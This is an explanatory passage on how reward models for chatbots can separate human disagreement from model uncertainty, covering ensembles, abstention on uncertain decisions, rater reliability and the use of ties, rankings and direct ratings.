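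The same paper estimates human disagreement in another experiment, by telling a language model to represent a diverse population and return a wide range of scores where people would differ. Both estimates go into the same training method, which keeps the chatbot closer to its original behaviour on responses with a high variance. With the ensemble, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the original chatbot from 29% to 5%, as judged by a larger reward model. Staying close to the original behaviour makes sense when the reward model is uncertain, but it is less clearly right when people disagree, because there is no particular reason to think the original chatbot's answer to a contested question is fair.

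### Dropping uncertain decisions

The diffusion model provides some of the clearest evidence that a predicted spread can reflect plain error. Wang and colleagues used it to choose among several candidate answers to a question by picking the one with the highest average score. They counted a decision as uncertain if the runner-up's sampled scores often beat the winner's. For pairs of responses, they used the measure that is highest when each response wins half the samples. They then dropped the least certain 30% of decisions. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

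| Task | Accuracy, all decisions | Accuracy, most certain 70% | Accuracy, dropped 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 50.8% | 57.0% | 36% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 44.7% | 48.3% | 36% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60.9% | 62.9% | 56% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62.9% | 64.3% | 60% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 69.4% | 70.4% | 67% |
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.8% | 88.1% | 64% |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 74.0% | 78.5% | 63% |

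A solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong regardless of people's tastes, so low accuracy on the dropped decisions means the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. This is useful for deciding when to trust the model, but a developer who sent these cases to a panel would often find that the panel agreed and the reward model was wrong. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the improvement could come from dropping the model's mistakes, contested pairs that no model could predict reliably, or both.

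The width of the spread may explain little of this result, though. When the top two candidates' average scores are close, the runner-up will often beat the winner in the samples, even if both spreads are narrow. An ordinary single-score model could also abstain when its top two scores are close, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. In an experiment that better shows what the width adds, Wang and colleagues made the model choose every time but subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each candidate's average score. Accuracy rose by only 0.06 to 0.38 points, depending on the task and the number of candidates.

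### Separating people from ignorance

One possible fix is to train several models that each predict a mean and a variance. The variation between their means measures lack of data, and the average of their predicted variances estimates disagreement. Using both measures is better than relying on either alone, but it fails when all the models share a weakness. Suppose none of the models can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, but the raters can, and they give correct proofs a 5 and incorrect ones a 1. Every model will learn to predict a wide spread for any proof, and because the models' predictions match, the calculation will classify the spread as human disagreement. More data won't help, but a more capable base model might, so a developer could check whether the spread shrinks when a stronger model replaces the current one.

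Using information about raters is another possible repair, but its success depends on what the model assumes about them. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability that depends on features such as age or background. This reliability multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a gap of 1, a rater with a reliability of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The scaling problem returns, because doubling every reliability and halving every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun solve this by fixing part of the reliability function in advance.

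All raters in this model share one true ranking and differ only in how closely they follow it. A rater who consistently prefers the lower-scoring response gets a negative reliability, which the paper describes as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, but the rater might just have different tastes. The researchers also compute confidence intervals for the scores and use the lower ends to choose cautiously among candidate responses. They prove that the expected shortfall from the ideal choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, so four times as much data halves it. More comparisons reduce uncertainty that comes from limited data, but they would not remove a real difference in taste.

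### Disagreement that comparisons miss

Two responses that give the same controversial advice can both be contested even though raters call the pair a tie. Comparing responses also misses this disagreement when every rater prefers the same one. Suppose A and B give the same advice, but A is better written. Half the raters like the advice and give A a 5 and B a 4. The other half dislike it and give A a 2 and B a 1. Every rater prefers A, but the two groups differ by three points on each response.

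Training on this pair makes the predicted spread less accurate. The correct means are 3.5 and 2.5, and the correct standard deviations are both 1.5. A mean-and-variance model with those values predicts that only 68% of raters will choose A, which gives a loss of 0.38. The model can bring the loss close to zero by shrinking both standard deviations, so it learns to predict almost no disagreement about either response.

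The same thing happens whenever raters disagree equally about every response to a prompt. If one rater values each response 3 points less than another rater does, their choices between responses can still be identical. This may be fairly common, because the two responses being compared often come from the same chatbot, as in HH-RLHF, and may share whatever makes them divisive.

Zhang and colleagues' correction for ties stops ties from pushing the predicted spreads down. But when the correlation is 1 and the standard deviations are equal, any spread then fits the ties equally well. The correction also does nothing when all the raters prefer A.

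The best defence of comparisons is that divisions shared by A and B don't matter for choosing between them, since every rater prefers A. A developer who only wants to find diverging pairs can ignore these divisions, but they matter to one who wants to know whether the chatbot should give this advice at all. One way to reveal them is to add a different kind of response, such as a polite refusal. If every rater would give the refusal a 3, those who like the advice will prefer A to the refusal and the others will prefer the refusal. That pair alone can't show whether raters disagree about A or about the refusal.

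### Ties, rankings and direct ratings

Forced choices also cause the opposite problem, because they make raters who have no preference look divided. The table shows how five situations appear in comparisons when raters form two equal groups.

| Situation | Group 1 rates A and B | Group 2 rates A and B | Forced choice | Choice with a tie option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are average | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | Even split | All tie |
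| Opposed tastes | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | Even split | Even split |
| Same divisive advice | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 | Even split | All tie |
| Same divisive advice, A better written | 5 and 4 | 2 and 1 | All choose A | All choose A |
| A is a little better | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 | All choose A | All choose A |

A tie option separates opposed tastes from indifference, which is why Saravanan and colleagues study abstention as well as repeated judgments. Offering ties also improves the scores. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if people sometimes see two responses as equal but can't say so, the learned strength of preference will differ significantly from the true one. Suppose 40% of raters prefer A, 10% prefer B and 50% have no preference. If they must choose and the indifferent raters split evenly, about 65% will pick A, which a Bradley-Terry model fits with a gap of 0.62.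 Among the raters with a preference, 80% pick A, which implies a gap of 1.39.

Developers also have to use the ties they collect. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the standard set-up discards tied samples along with finer grades of preference. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, so one vote for A and three ties give the same 62.5% share as two votes for A, one for B and one tie. They then remove every pair with an exactly even share, which includes pairs that every rater called a tie but also pairs that split the raters evenly. A model most needs the evenly split pairs to learn about disagreement.

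Another option is to collect rankings of three or more responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that these rankings, the "ternary preferences" of the paper's subtitle, can identify hidden types of rater that pairwise choices miss. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is an even split, just as it would be if all the raters ranked at random. But in the rankings B never comes first, whereas random rankings would put it first a third of the time. Rankings would still miss a disagreement among raters about advice that all three responses give.

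Direct ratings distinguish all five situations in the table if the same raters score both responses. They also have a fixed scale, which removes the arbitrary multiplier.

But ratings also reflect how strict each rater is, which comparisons usefully leave out. A strict rater may give every response a point less than a generous one, which widens the spread even though the two agree about everything else. Within a single prompt, strictness looks the same as an objection to advice that both responses give. To distinguish them, a developer has to follow each rater across many prompts. A strict rater will give low scores everywhere, while a rater who objects to the advice will give them only where it appears. Subtracting each rater's average score removes most of the effect of strictness, but this requires a dataset that records who gave each rating and includes many prompts per rater.
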